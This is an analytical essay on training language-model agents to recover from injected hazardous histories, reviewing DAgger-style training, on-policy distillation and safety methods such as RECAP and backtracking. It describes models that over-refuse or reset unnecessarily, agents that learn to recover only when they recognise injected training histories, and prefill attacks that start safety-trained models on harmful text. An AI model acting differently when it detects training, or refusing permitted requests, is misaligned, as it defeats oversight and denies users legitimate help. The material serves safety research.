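Training lowers the average error over the injected histories. To see what this implies for the agent's own, sort the hazardous histories into kinds. Let q(k) be the share of kind k among the injected histories, d(k) its share among the agent's own, and e(k) the chance that the agent fails to recover from it. Then

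error in use = sum of d(k) × e(k) = sum of [d(k) / q(k)] × q(k) × e(k) ≤ C × error in training

where C is the largest value of d(k)/q(k).

Suppose that in kind A the agent never checked for another copy and treats the archive as clutter, while in kind B it knows this is the only copy and decides to delete it anyway. A developer trying to write dangerous histories may well write mostly kind B, because the danger is obvious in the text, but the agent's own accidents may be mostly kind A.

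| | Kind A | Kind B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error after training | 30% | 1% | – |
| Share of injected histories | 10% | 90% | 3.9% |
| Share of the agent's own histories | 90% | 10% | 27.1% |

The developer measures an error rate of 3.9 percent in training, but users experience an error rate of 27.1 percent. C is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the bound allows up to 9 × 3.9 = 35.1 percent.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, prove a version for whole tasks. If a learner trains on an expert's demonstrations and errs in a fraction e of the expert's states, its extra cost over T steps is at most T × C × u × e, where u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. For 100 steps, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and u = 5, DAgger's bound is 0.5. The bound for demonstrations is 4.5 if C = 9, and from C = 20 upwards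 it is no better than the quadratic bound of 10.

If the injected set contains no histories of kind A, C is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error in use. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) states that, for distributions of starting states in general, the mismatch is finite only if the training distribution includes everything that occurs in the target distribution. It also notes that the mismatch can't exceed the number of states if the training distribution is uniform. A developer who doesn't know which hazards the agent will get into could therefore include 20 kinds in equal shares, which keeps C at 20 or below.

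A developer who knows something about the agent's own mix can do better. Spencer and colleagues propose weighting each training example by the ratio between the learner's distribution and the expert's. In the table, each error on kind A then counts nine times and each error on kind B counts one-ninth of a time, which makes the weighted training error exactly 27.1 percent. The developer has to run the agent to find the mix, but doesn't need an expert to label those runs.

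Histories have to be grouped by kind because two long histories are almost never identical, and a ratio between the probabilities of exact texts would be extremely large. This grouping assumes that the agent recovers equally well from injected histories and its own histories of the same kind. If the assumption holds, the gap between training and use should be largest where hazards the agent often meets are rare in the injected set.

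### 2. The target must be right for the state the history has reached

Training makes the target more likely after its prefix, whether or not the target is a good response to that prefix. Huszár proved that a model can learn the wrong distribution when training changes the prefix but keeps the original target.

The disk-cleaning agent can reasonably delete the archive to free space if it has verified a second copy on another drive. If it hasn't, it should look for something else to clear or ask the user. A developer who always uses "stop and ask" as the target will teach the agent to abandon tasks it could finish safely. Rewarding every refusal has the same problem. One remedy is to include pairs of histories that differ only in whether the second copy exists, with a different correct action for each.

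Wrong targets can also accumulate. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that ALVINN removed 15 images from its store at a time. Ten were those with the lowest error, since the network had already learned them. Pomerleau chose the other five at random because the human driver sometimes steered wrongly for a moment. The network couldn't learn examples with wrong steering, so their error stayed high, and they would have filled the store if ALVINN had discarded only easy examples. A developer who keeps only the histories that an agent still gets wrong will likewise keep those with faulty targets or faulty scoring.

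Training on targets chosen for the state the agent has reached should work better than training on the original continuations, especially where the injected mistake changes what the agent ought to do next. Two training sets with the same injected histories, one with each kind of target, could test this.

### 3. A fixed set of injected histories goes stale

An agent's own hazards change as it learns, so a fixed set of injected ones can stop matching them. Suppose that in 100,000 ordinary runs the agent gets into 90 hazards of kind A and 810 of kind B, and that the injected set has the same mix. The training error of 3.9 percent is then also the error in ordinary runs, and about 35 runs end in harm.

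Other training then makes the agent much less likely to delete something it knows is the only copy, and kind B falls to 10 hazards. Kind A now makes up 90 percent of the total, so the agent's error on its own hazards rises to 27.1 percent, although it has become no worse at recovering from either kind. Harmful runs fall to about 27. The injected set still consists mostly of kind B, which the agent now rarely meets and nearly always handles correctly.

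Ross et al., Laskey et al. and Zhang et al. all avoid this by updating their data as the policy changes. In a short training run, a fixed dataset should do about as well as an updated one, but in a longer run it should fall behind as the policy moves away from its starting point.

### 4. If an act can't be undone, the history must stop before it

Recovery practice can prevent only harm that is still avoidable when the agent takes over. In the backup example, the injected history should end after the agent says it will delete the archive but before it issues the command.

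If the history instead ends just after the deletion and the reward depends only on whether the database survives, all 16 rollouts in a GRPO group get the same score, so the agent learns nothing from them. Spencer and colleagues similarly argue that when a task forks between good and bad outcomes, even the best actions are useless after a wrong turn, so no bound based on recovery helps.

A history that starts after the deletion can still be useful with a different reward. The agent could learn to tell the user about the deletion at once, and to stop writing to the disk in case someone can restore the data. This might make the agent more honest and limit further damage, but the number of deleted databases should stay about the same.

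For other acts, the last safe moment is less obvious. An agent that starts a script that deletes old archives an hour later can still recover after issuing the command. But once it sends a password to an outside address, nothing it does on its own machine will make the password secret again. For each kind of hazard, a developer has to find the last point at which the harm is avoidable.

### 5. Loss on the prefix teaches the mistake

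These results predict that imitation with a loss on the whole history will raise the entry rate, and that a loss starting after the prefix will not raise it directly. The last row of the first table shows a possible result of using the whole-history loss, in which better recovery and more frequent hazards cancel out.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the prefix out of the loss, even though its prefixes come from correct solutions to mathematics problems. The current model would hardly ever have written these prefixes, and in the paper's experiments, training on them made reinforcement learning unstable. Hazardous prefixes also contain a mistake, which gives developers another reason to leave them out of the loss.

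Including the injected prefix in the loss does less damage in GRPO than in imitation learning. GRPO weights each rollout by its reward minus the group's average, so the weights add up to zero. Because all the rollouts share the prefix, the above-average ones raise the probability of its tokens exactly as much as the below-average ones lower it. The effects cancel only approximately if the method divides each rollout's loss by its length or limits large updates.

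Because of this cancellation, covering the prefix also wouldn't teach the agent to avoid the decision. The entry rate can fall only indirectly, through changes to the network that controls behaviour both before and after the decision. Setlur and colleagues found an effect of this kind when training only on problems with a prefix also improved performance on the same problems without one.

### 6. An agent may learn to recover only from histories it can recognise as injected

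Suppose every injected history has a feature that the agent's own histories lack, such as a different writing style. An agent that recovers from all hazards then earns the same training reward as one that recovers only when the feature is present. Because the rewards are equal, the result depends on which behaviour is easier for the initial model to learn.

Pomerleau once trained ALVINN on a dirt road that was hard to distinguish from its surroundings but had a clear ditch on the right. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on its left. It had learned to steer mainly by the ditch and had developed only weak detectors for the road. Pomerleau observed that such networks tend to rely on anything that consistently accompanies the correct steering direction, and recommended more varied training.

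Injected agent histories can differ from an agent's own in more than style. The reasoning may be shorter than usual, the file dates may not match the machine's clock, or an archive mentioned in the history may be missing from the disk. An agent's history consists largely of text the agent supposedly wrote, so a different author may be easier to detect than a different driver would be from a photograph of the road.

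This is a special case of poor coverage. Within kind A, all the injected histories have the feature and none of the agent's own do, so C is infinite even if the two sets otherwise look identical.

Including ordinary runs in training helps little if they rarely enter the hazard. Suppose half of all episodes start from injected histories and half are ordinary runs, 1 in 500 of which enters the hazard. An agent that recovers only when the feature is present then loses reward in at most 1 episode in 1,000. Removing the feature from some injected histories makes this agent lose reward more often. If 20 percent of them lack it, the agent can lose reward in up to 10 percent of all episodes.

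A test on new injected histories from the same source wouldn't reveal this problem, because those histories would share the feature. If the prediction is right, the agent could recover very well on such a test but no better than before on its own histories.

### 7. Even unrealistic histories may help somewhat

Training with random words in the prefix improved image captioning, though less than training with the model's own words did. Unrealistic histories might similarly teach an agent a habit that doesn't depend on their details. For example, a history in which the agent has decided to delete a backup for no good reason could still give it practice checking what a file is before deleting it.

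ALVINN is also an example of partial transfer, because it learned the basic skill from artificial examples but failed where they didn't cover what the real road contained. Pomerleau first trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, and it then drove a real van along a 400-metre path through woods in sun, rain and snow. But when the artificial roads were straighter than the test road, it had trouble with a sharp bend.

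A result by Laskey and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit, and also shows how small it can be. They prove that the learner's total error in use differs from its total error in training by at most

T × √(KL / 2)

where KL is the divergence between the runs that the robot produces and those that the disturbed expert produces, and the loss per step is at most 1. An expert who always acts the same way never produces the robot's deviations, so without noise the divergence can be infinite. Noise that gives every deviation some chance makes it smaller. But the total error can't exceed T anyway, so the bound means something only if the divergence is below 2. Reducing it from infinity to 50 is an improvement on paper that guarantees nothing about performance.

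If the statements in injected histories are often absurd, the agent may also come to trust its own record less and repeat checks it has already made. The predicted gain from unrealistic mistakes is therefore modest, and smaller than the gain from mistakes resembling the agent's own. This is consistent with the prediction about recognisable histories, because under this reward the agent can learn the narrow rule but doesn't have to.

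### Where the analogy is weak

An agent that trains on a reward has no expert to supply the right action. If it recovers from an injected history 1 percent of the time, only about 15 percent of groups of 16 rollouts will contain a success. The coverage bound limits the error in use relative to the error in training, but it doesn't show that a reward will make the training error small.

Reinforcement learning theory gives a different reason for choosing starting points. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) measures difficulty by the largest ratio between how often a policy, usually the best possible one, visits a state and how often training starts there. The best possible agent never deletes the only backup, so by this measure training need not start from states where that has happened. Starting half of all episodes in hazardous states doubles the ratio for every other state.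 Recovery practice is useful because the trained agent will still make mistakes, which this measure doesn't account for.

Setlur and colleagues prove that training on given prefixes alongside the original problems leaves the best policy unchanged, but they assume that each prefix comes from a correct solution and that one optimal policy could have produced them all. Their proof therefore doesn't cover hazardous histories, which no optimal policy would have produced. The conclusion can still hold if the agent can tell from the context what state the machine is in, because it can then choose the best action in every state. It can fail if the context is false. Suppose an injected history reports that an archive has no second copy, but the developer left one on the training machine. Deleting the archive then frees space and destroys nothing, so the reward may favour an action that would destroy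 the only copy if the report were true.

Language models have also learned a lot before this training begins, whereas the kart-racing learner could not steer at the edge of the track until an expert showed it how. A current language model, asked in a fresh conversation whether to delete a company's only backup, would almost certainly advise against it. Its mistakes in long tasks are more likely to be failures to apply what it has learned. Practice on kind B might therefore also help with kind A. If it reduced the error on kind A from 30 to 5 percent, the error in use would be 4.6 percent instead of 27.1, with the same injected histories. I think this is the best reason to expect injected histories to work better than the coverage bound suggests.

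Capable learners may also have less need for forced states. Laskey and colleagues note that noise brings no improvement if the robot can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. The favourable result for behaviour cloning by Foster and colleagues also suggests this. But getting enough data is difficult when hazards are rare. In the earlier example with 10,000 demonstrations, the guarantee still allowed the learner to depart from its expert in 0.17 percent of runs. If hazards arise in 0.2 percent of runs, the learner could meet that guarantee and still act wrongly in 85 percent of the hazardous ones.

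The bounds describe worst cases, which standard tests rarely produce. Spencer and colleagues trained cloned policies on 25 expert runs in each of seven common control tasks. The cloned policy matched the expert at balancing a pole, slightly exceeded it on a simulated running robot, and did worst on a four-legged robot, where it still earned about 80 percent of the expert's reward. They conclude that these tasks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see in real systems such as self-driving cars. These results are consistent with the bounds, but they are a reason not to treat C × training error as a forecast. An agent with a large C may still recover well from its own mistakes, and the only way to find out is to test it on them.

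## Does DAgger-style training work for language-model agents?

Several groups have trained agents on states the agents reached themselves, with a stronger model as the expert. They used ordinary tasks such as fixing software bugs, because a program can check whether the agent succeeded, while safety is much harder to score.

*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) gives an example of such data. A small model in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, had to go outside and look at some animals. For ten turns it cycled through commands to go outside, open "outside" and look around, but never tried the door. GPT-5.4-mini then took over, opened the door and finished the task within five turns. A recording of the expert doing the task from the start would not have contained the state where the small model got stuck.

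### Handing over partway through

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, built a training set from handovers of this kind:

1. The model in training, called the student, starts fixing a bug in a real codebase.
2. At a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30, the expert takes over with the same history and files. The procedure rewrites the history in the expert's format, but doesn't tell the expert that another model produced it.
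3. The expert works to the end. The run enters the training set only if the finished code passes all the unit tests.
4. The student trains by imitation on the expert's turns. Its own turns stay in the context, but the loss leaves them out.

The student wrote the history at the handover, so it is an own prefix for the student and an injected prefix for the expert. Only the expert's first decision follows a history that the student produced entirely by itself, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies. The advantage is that each run has an ending that unit tests can check.

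In the main experiment, the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on 2,000 successful runs by the expert. The table shows the student's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
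| 961 handovers and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 handovers and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, with loss on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The mixture with 961 full expert runs used about a third less data than the 3,000 full runs and did better. With 500 problems, each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the 3-point gap is not conclusive by itself. A smaller student with 7 billion parameters also improved, from 13.3 to 17 percent on a related test.

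Including the student's turns in the loss removed almost all of the larger student's gain, even though every run had ended in success. This fits the prediction that computing loss on the prefix trains the student to make the mistake. Including those turns made no difference for the smaller student.

The repetition filter removed runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. These runs made up 3.6 percent of the larger student's data and had all passed the unit tests, but leaving them in lowered the result by 3.6 points.

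Lauffer and colleagues also compared handover times, using small training sets of equal size. Students trained with early, middle and late handovers solved 31.0, 32.4 and 32.6 percent of the 500 problems. These results differ by at most 8 problems, and none is far above the untrained student's 31.2 percent, so they are weak evidence about when to switch.

### Alternating turn by turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. The expert takes each turn with probability β and the student takes the rest, but the training target always comes from the expert. The five rounds had 512 tasks each, with β set to 1 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three.

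The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. This table gives their results on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of successful expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
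| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and expert alternate | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Alternating turns beat on-policy distillation, the strongest existing method in the comparison, by 3.9 and 3.6 points, and imitation by 4.4 and 6.4 points. The comparison with GRPO is not fair because GRPO used a separate training set of only 293 tasks.

The imitation students may have done worse partly because they had only 684 expert runs to learn from. But alternating turns also did better with equal numbers of training samples. On a 100-problem subset, it reached 26 percent, while imitation peaked at 20 percent before falling to 19. Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the student's probabilities were from the expert's in states the student had reached. Under imitation, this distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while with alternating turns it fell to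 about 0.10 and stayed there.

Alternating did better than letting the student start and the expert finish, which is surprising because the second method produces long, unbroken student histories, more like those the student will face in use. When β is 0.6, the chance that the student takes any given five consecutive turns is only about 1 percent, so most of the alternating histories are mixtures that neither model would have produced alone. The expert's frequent turns may have kept the runs moving, as occasional expert actions did when Mario got stuck.

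### Changing only who reached the state

These comparisons change several things at once, including how much data the student gets and how the runs end. *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the state. Its agent writes programs that test a chip design in a simulator before the chip is made. The simulator reports how much of the design each program exercises, and the agent then rewrites the program to exercise more of it.

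The agent sees only the design, its latest draft and the simulator's report, so one model can write the draft and another can write the repair without reconstructing a longer history. The researchers had the expert write all the repairs, and kept the number of examples and the simulator budget equal. A student trained on repairs of its own drafts did better than one trained on repairs of the expert's drafts. They tested both students on a fixed set of drafts by the student model, which directly measures how well each learned to recover from the student's mistakes. Choosing the worst drafts for repair also worked better than choosing the best, the median or a random selection.

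Three stages of training raised the pass rate of a 4-billion-parameter student model from 28.4 to 69.2 percent, above the expert's 63.9 percent. Most of the gain came in the first stage, which used only the expert's own drafts and repairs and brought the student to 60.2 percent. In this case, practice on the student's drafts usefully supplemented ordinary demonstrations but did not replace them.

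### On-policy distillation

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own response and the expert assesses each token. The usual training signal for a token is

log P_expert(token | prefix) − log P_student(token | prefix)

Training makes the token more likely when the value is positive and less likely when it is negative. If the disk-cleaning student gives the word "delete" a probability of 0.6 and the expert gives it 0.01 after the same history, the signal is log(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1.

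This signal, averaged over the student's own choices, is −KL[student ‖ expert]. Huszár preferred this direction of the KL divergence, but here the expert's probabilities replace the unknown true ones.

As in DAgger, the expert responds to states that the student reached, but it only scores what the student wrote instead of supplying the right action. If the student never writes "ask the user", the scores can make "delete" less likely without directly teaching the student to ask. The method also requires the expert's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal for their models.

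The gains on mathematics are large. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and measured its average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. GRPO raised the average from 22.5 to 30.8 percent, and on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter expert raised it to 39.4 percent.

DAgger-style training also works for language-model agents. In *State-OPD* (2026), it raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average success on household, science and shopping tasks from 14.0 to 26.1 percent. The expert, which is eight times as large, reached 33.3 percent.

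In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how often the expert should act during this kind of training. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student worked on the same three types of task.

| Expert's share of turns during training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 throughout (ordinary on-policy distillation) | 16.1% |
| 25% throughout | 16.1% |
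| 50% throughout | 15.6% |
| 75% throughout | 14.8% |
| Falling from 100% to 0, slowly at both ends | 19.9% |
| Falling from 100% to 0, at a steady rate | 17.0% |
| Falling exponentially | 15.8% |

Keeping the share of expert turns constant raised partial-credit scores but not the number of tasks completed. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that these students learned to copy intermediate steps but not to recover without help. Only one of the schedules that reduced the expert's share over time was clearly better than ordinary distillation, so the shape of the schedule seems to matter as much as withdrawing the expert, or else the results are noisy. The best mixing rate is still an open question. When *State-OPD* repeated the comparison with a different expert, the best schedule helped a 1.7-billion-parameter student (20.4 against 18.9 percent) but not a 4-billion-parameter one (25.2 against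 26.1).

### When the expert continues a messy history badly

All these methods assume that the expert can choose good actions in the student's state. But the expert is also a language model, and mistakes in its context can lead it to choose bad ones too.

Ma and colleagues had expert models solve mathematics problems from the beginning and from partial solutions written by the student. They tested three versions of the expert: the original, one further trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and one further trained with reinforcement learning on the student's partial solutions. When training the third version, they computed the loss only on the expert's own continuation.

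| Expert | From the beginning | From the student's work | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 4.14 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.60% | 54.15% | 7.45 |
| After training on the student's work | 60.20% | 56.70% | 3.50 |

Ordinary training made the expert better at mathematics but barely better at continuing someone else's solution. The expert that had practised on the student's work did slightly worse on its own, but students learned more from it. In plain on-policy distillation, it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average from 39.4 to 41.3 percent.

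This is also an experiment on injected histories, with the expert as the learner. Practice on a weaker model's partial solutions improved the expert's accuracy by 3.0 points on such solutions and by 2.4 points on fresh problems. Ordinary training, on fresh problems, improved it by 0.5 points on partial solutions and 3.8 points on fresh problems. Practice on injected histories therefore transferred to fresh problems much better than the reverse. The experiment didn't measure whether the expert became better at recovering from its own mistakes.

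An agent's history contains the student's reasoning as well as its actions, and the reasoning can cause most of the harm when an expert takes over. *State-OPD* describes an expert that took over household tasks from a 4-billion-parameter student, after seeing either the student's whole history or only the actions and their results. When the expert took over within the first 10 turns, its completion rates in the two conditions differed by less than 1 percentage point. When it took over between turns 21 and 30, it completed about 10 percent of tasks with the reasoning and 30 percent without it. The test used only 32 handover points, and the 95 percent interval for this difference runs from 5 to 37 percentage points.

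When the expert could see the student's earlier reasoning, its probabilities also moved closer to the student's in later turns, even though its help was getting worse. A small gap between their probabilities can therefore mean that the expert is following the student. Hiding that reasoning from the expert, but not from the student, raised the student's success on household tasks from 32.4 to 41.7 percent.

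Strong commercial models may have trouble with messy histories too. In *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over partway through 142 desktop tasks that a weaker model had failed. It completed 63.3 percent of them, compared with 72.1 percent of the full benchmark when it started from the beginning. These tasks are probably harder than average, so the messy histories may explain only part of the gap. The paper's training method uses the student as the expert, gives it written hints about each task, and keeps only the continuations that succeed.

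In *TISD* (2026), an expert's continuation rescued only 24 of 181 failed coding attempts, although many of those problems were probably hard to begin with. If an expert rarely succeeds, a method that keeps only successful runs collects little data from the situations where the student most needs help.

A short correction may be enough when the expert knows what to do. In *VH-GPO* (2026), a small student completed 94.8 percent of household tasks after training on brief expert corrections followed by its own successful continuations, compared with 87.0 percent when it trained on everything the expert did after taking over. General ability is also a poor guide to choosing an expert. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) trained students on the same number of successful runs from each expert, and the expert that solved the fewest tasks produced the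 best students.

### Evidence on coverage, targets and renewal

The first prediction was that recovery carries over only as far as the training histories cover the agent's own. The chip-testing experiment supports this most directly, because it changed only who wrote the draft. The desktop experiments also give it some support, since handovers spread over steps 1 to 20 led to a score of 45.7, compared with 41.0 to 43.2 for narrower ranges. But most of these experiments compare the student's own states with an expert's clean ones, so they don't show whether the student's own mistakes are better training material than carefully chosen injected mistakes.

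The second prediction, that the target must fit the state, also has good support. Success rose by 9 points when the student's reasoning was hidden from the expert, which changed the targets but not how the student produced its histories. No experiment tested the more extreme case of keeping the original continuation after changing the history.

There is less evidence for the third prediction, that a fixed set of histories goes stale. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that training in stages, with new drafts from the current student, worked better than pooling the same data. But staged training also changes the order of the examples, which alone may affect the result. Lauffer and colleagues' handovers and Ma and colleagues' partial solutions both helped without being renewed, which the prediction allows when training runs are short.

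### Why rare hazards are different

These students failed most of their tasks, so their ordinary runs contained many mistakes to correct. Suppose instead that a student working alone decides to delete the only backup in 1 run in 500, always at a single turn, and that the expert never does. Across the 2,560 runs in the five rounds of alternating turns, the student took an average of 28 percent of the turns, so it would have made that decision about 1.4 times in total.

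Handovers would collect even fewer examples. The expert has to take over after the decision but before the deletion, and if the switch turn is drawn at random from about 30, it falls at that point in roughly one run in 30. A set of 961 handovers would then contain about 0.06 such histories on average, or one for every 16 sets of that size.

Checking whether the task succeeded would not make up for this. A run that deleted the backup would pass a check that 40 gigabytes are free, just as runs full of pointless repetition passed the unit tests. The final benchmark would not reveal the problem either, because 500 tasks would contain about one such decision, and the sampling error on the success rate is around 10 tasks.

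## Does recovery learned from injected mistakes carry over to ordinary use?

If ordinary runs contain almost no dangerous decisions, a developer can write some into the history. Researchers have tried this on chat models since 2024, and later on reasoning models and agents. Their most informative tests for ordinary use are those without injected text, where the model has to cope with its own output.

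### Refusing after a harmful start

Whether a chat model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96 percent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the version without safety training and started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", which cut the share of harmful answers from 69 to 2 percent. When they started safety-trained models' answers with harmful text instead, the share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than half as the openings got longer.

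Qi and colleagues attribute this to a gap in training much like exposure bias. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own openings, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely reaches a harmful passage where it could be rewarded for stopping. They therefore trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This extended the effect of safety training further into a harmful answer and often made the model more robust to attacks.

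In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that safety training changes early tokens much more than later ones. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, can also affect the later tokens. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), preference training in stages suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training.

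Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead taught models to start again. They took unsafe answers from an existing dataset and cut each one off at a random point where a classifier already judged it unsafe. They then trained the model to continue with a reset marker and a safe answer. In use, the software deletes everything before the marker, so the user sees only the new answer. This reverses the mistake only because the deleted text has not yet had any effect, so the method would not restore a database that a model had already deleted.

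They tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts without injected text. After supervised training on the reset examples, Llama-3-8B used the reset marker on only 0.2 percent of prompts and gave unsafe answers to 4.8 percent, little better than the 5.3 percent for a model trained without those examples. They then added preference training, using some pairs in which resetting was preferred to continuing an unsafe answer and others in which finishing a safe answer was preferred to resetting. After this, the model reset on 49.9 percent of prompts and gave unsafe answers to 1.5 percent, compared with 5.2 percent after ordinary preference training. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 10.8 to 6.1 percent.

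Both stages used unsafe openings from the same dataset, so the unfamiliarity of those openings can't fully explain why the first stage had so little effect. Comparing a reset with a bad continuation apparently taught the models more than examples of resetting did. But the models often reset unnecessarily. On safety prompts, Llama-3-8B restarted half its answers, although only about 5 percent would otherwise have been unsafe, and users waited about a second longer. The models almost never reset on prompts unrelated to safety.

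### Continuing another model's reasoning

Reasoning models can go wrong before they start their answer. Peng and colleagues, who developed RECAP (2025, revised August 2026), first measured how strongly these models follow reasoning that another model began. Five of their six models were small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe and the safest of these five, and had all six models continue from each opening. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to 313 harmful requests.

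| Model that continues | No injection | Opening from the least safe model (Qwen 1.5B) | Opening from the safest model (Qwen 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B (trained differently) | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

Among the first five models, the unsafe opening lowered the other four models' scores by an average of 36.4 percent, and the safer opening raised the other four's by an average of 91.7 percent. These are averages of relative changes, and the second is so large mainly because the smallest model started at 14. In percentage points, the average fall was 21 and the average rise was 20.

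The least safe and safest models also continued their own openings, and their scores hardly changed. Restarting from a saved opening therefore has little effect by itself, and the content is what matters. The content also explains why Qwen3-4B, which was already safer than the 32B model, became less safe when it continued the 32B model's opening.

### Training with RECAP

RECAP rewards a model for overriding injected reasoning that starts toward the wrong response. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, which is a harmless request to stop a program. The injected reasoning begins with the conclusion that the request is unsafe, and the model earns a high reward only if it changes course and explains how to stop the process. For harmful requests, the injected reasoning instead begins with steps toward complying.

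A 7-billion-parameter model generated the unsafe openings. It produced five pieces of reasoning for each harmful request, and a classifier helped select an unsafe one. To get overcautious openings, Peng and colleagues trained the same model further on safety examples alone until it often refused harmless requests too.

They trained the Llama 8B and Qwen 14B models from the table on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests, but none of the mathematics problems, came with injected reasoning of up to 500 words. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 rollouts per prompt.

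The control models were trained on the same prompts with the same algorithm, but without injection. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, except in the last two rows, which give the percentage of helpful answers.

| Test | Injected reasoning in the test? | Llama 8B: control → RECAP | Qwen 14B: control → RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | No | 96.8 → 99.7 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
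| The same requests | Yes | 79.2 → 98.7 | 80.5 → 98.1 |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | No | 72.9 → 88.8 | 77.6 → 91.7 |
| Disguised harmful requests (FORTRESS) | No | 68.9 → 86.8 | 67.9 → 80.2 |
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | No | 78.0 → 91.9 | 96.8 → 96.8 |
| Harmless requests (FORTRESS) | No | 82.8 → 91.8 | 95.0 → 97.6 |

Peng and colleagues summarise these results as average relative gains of 12.3 percent on openly harmful requests, 21.0 percent on disguised ones and 7.8 percent on harmless ones. The gain on openly harmful requests is weak evidence about ordinary use, because it includes the test with injected reasoning. Without that test, the gain is about 1.5 percent, though the control models had little room to improve.

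The 21.0 percent is much better evidence of transfer, since none of the disguised requests came with injected reasoning. On WildJailbreak, the 8B model's unsafe answers fell from 27 to 11 percent. On a sample of 250 responses, human annotators judged 93 percent safe with RECAP and 82 percent without it. Helpfulness on harmless requests rose or stayed the same, so the extra safety did not come from refusing more often. Mathematics scores also held up.

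In Peng and colleagues' tests, RECAP also made the models safer against more determined users, including some who controlled more of the reasoning or tried repeatedly, and against disguises that did not appear in training.

The models appear to have learned a fairly general habit of checking their own reasoning. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP-trained model reconsidered its reasoning in 74 percent of cases, against 44 percent for the control. When a test did include injected reasoning, 69 percent of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning. The model was therefore not just reacting to the end of the injected text, although it might still recognise such text.

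In one example, both models' reasoning identified what a disguised request was really about, but only the RECAP-trained model's reasoning went on to consider whether to help. Identifying the request's meaning was not a mistake, so reconsidering at that point was not recovery. The scores count only final answers, so they can't show whether the RECAP-trained model began unsafe reasoning less often or abandoned it more often.

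These tests resemble the training more than an agent's accidents would. A model that falls for a disguised request has presumably started to reason about how to comply, and the unsafe openings used in training contain the same kind of reasoning. In the disk-cleaning example the user means no harm, and the danger comes from something the agent failed to check. RECAP's models also had no tools and no files to damage.

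### How much to inject

Further experiments on the 8B model varied the share of harmful requests that came with injected reasoning. These runs used only the 2,000 safety prompts, and the harmless requests had no injection.

| Share of harmful requests with injection | Safe, injected reasoning in the test | Safe, WildJailbreak | Safe, FORTRESS | Helpful, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 90.4 |
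| 25% | 95.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 92.0 |
| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 |

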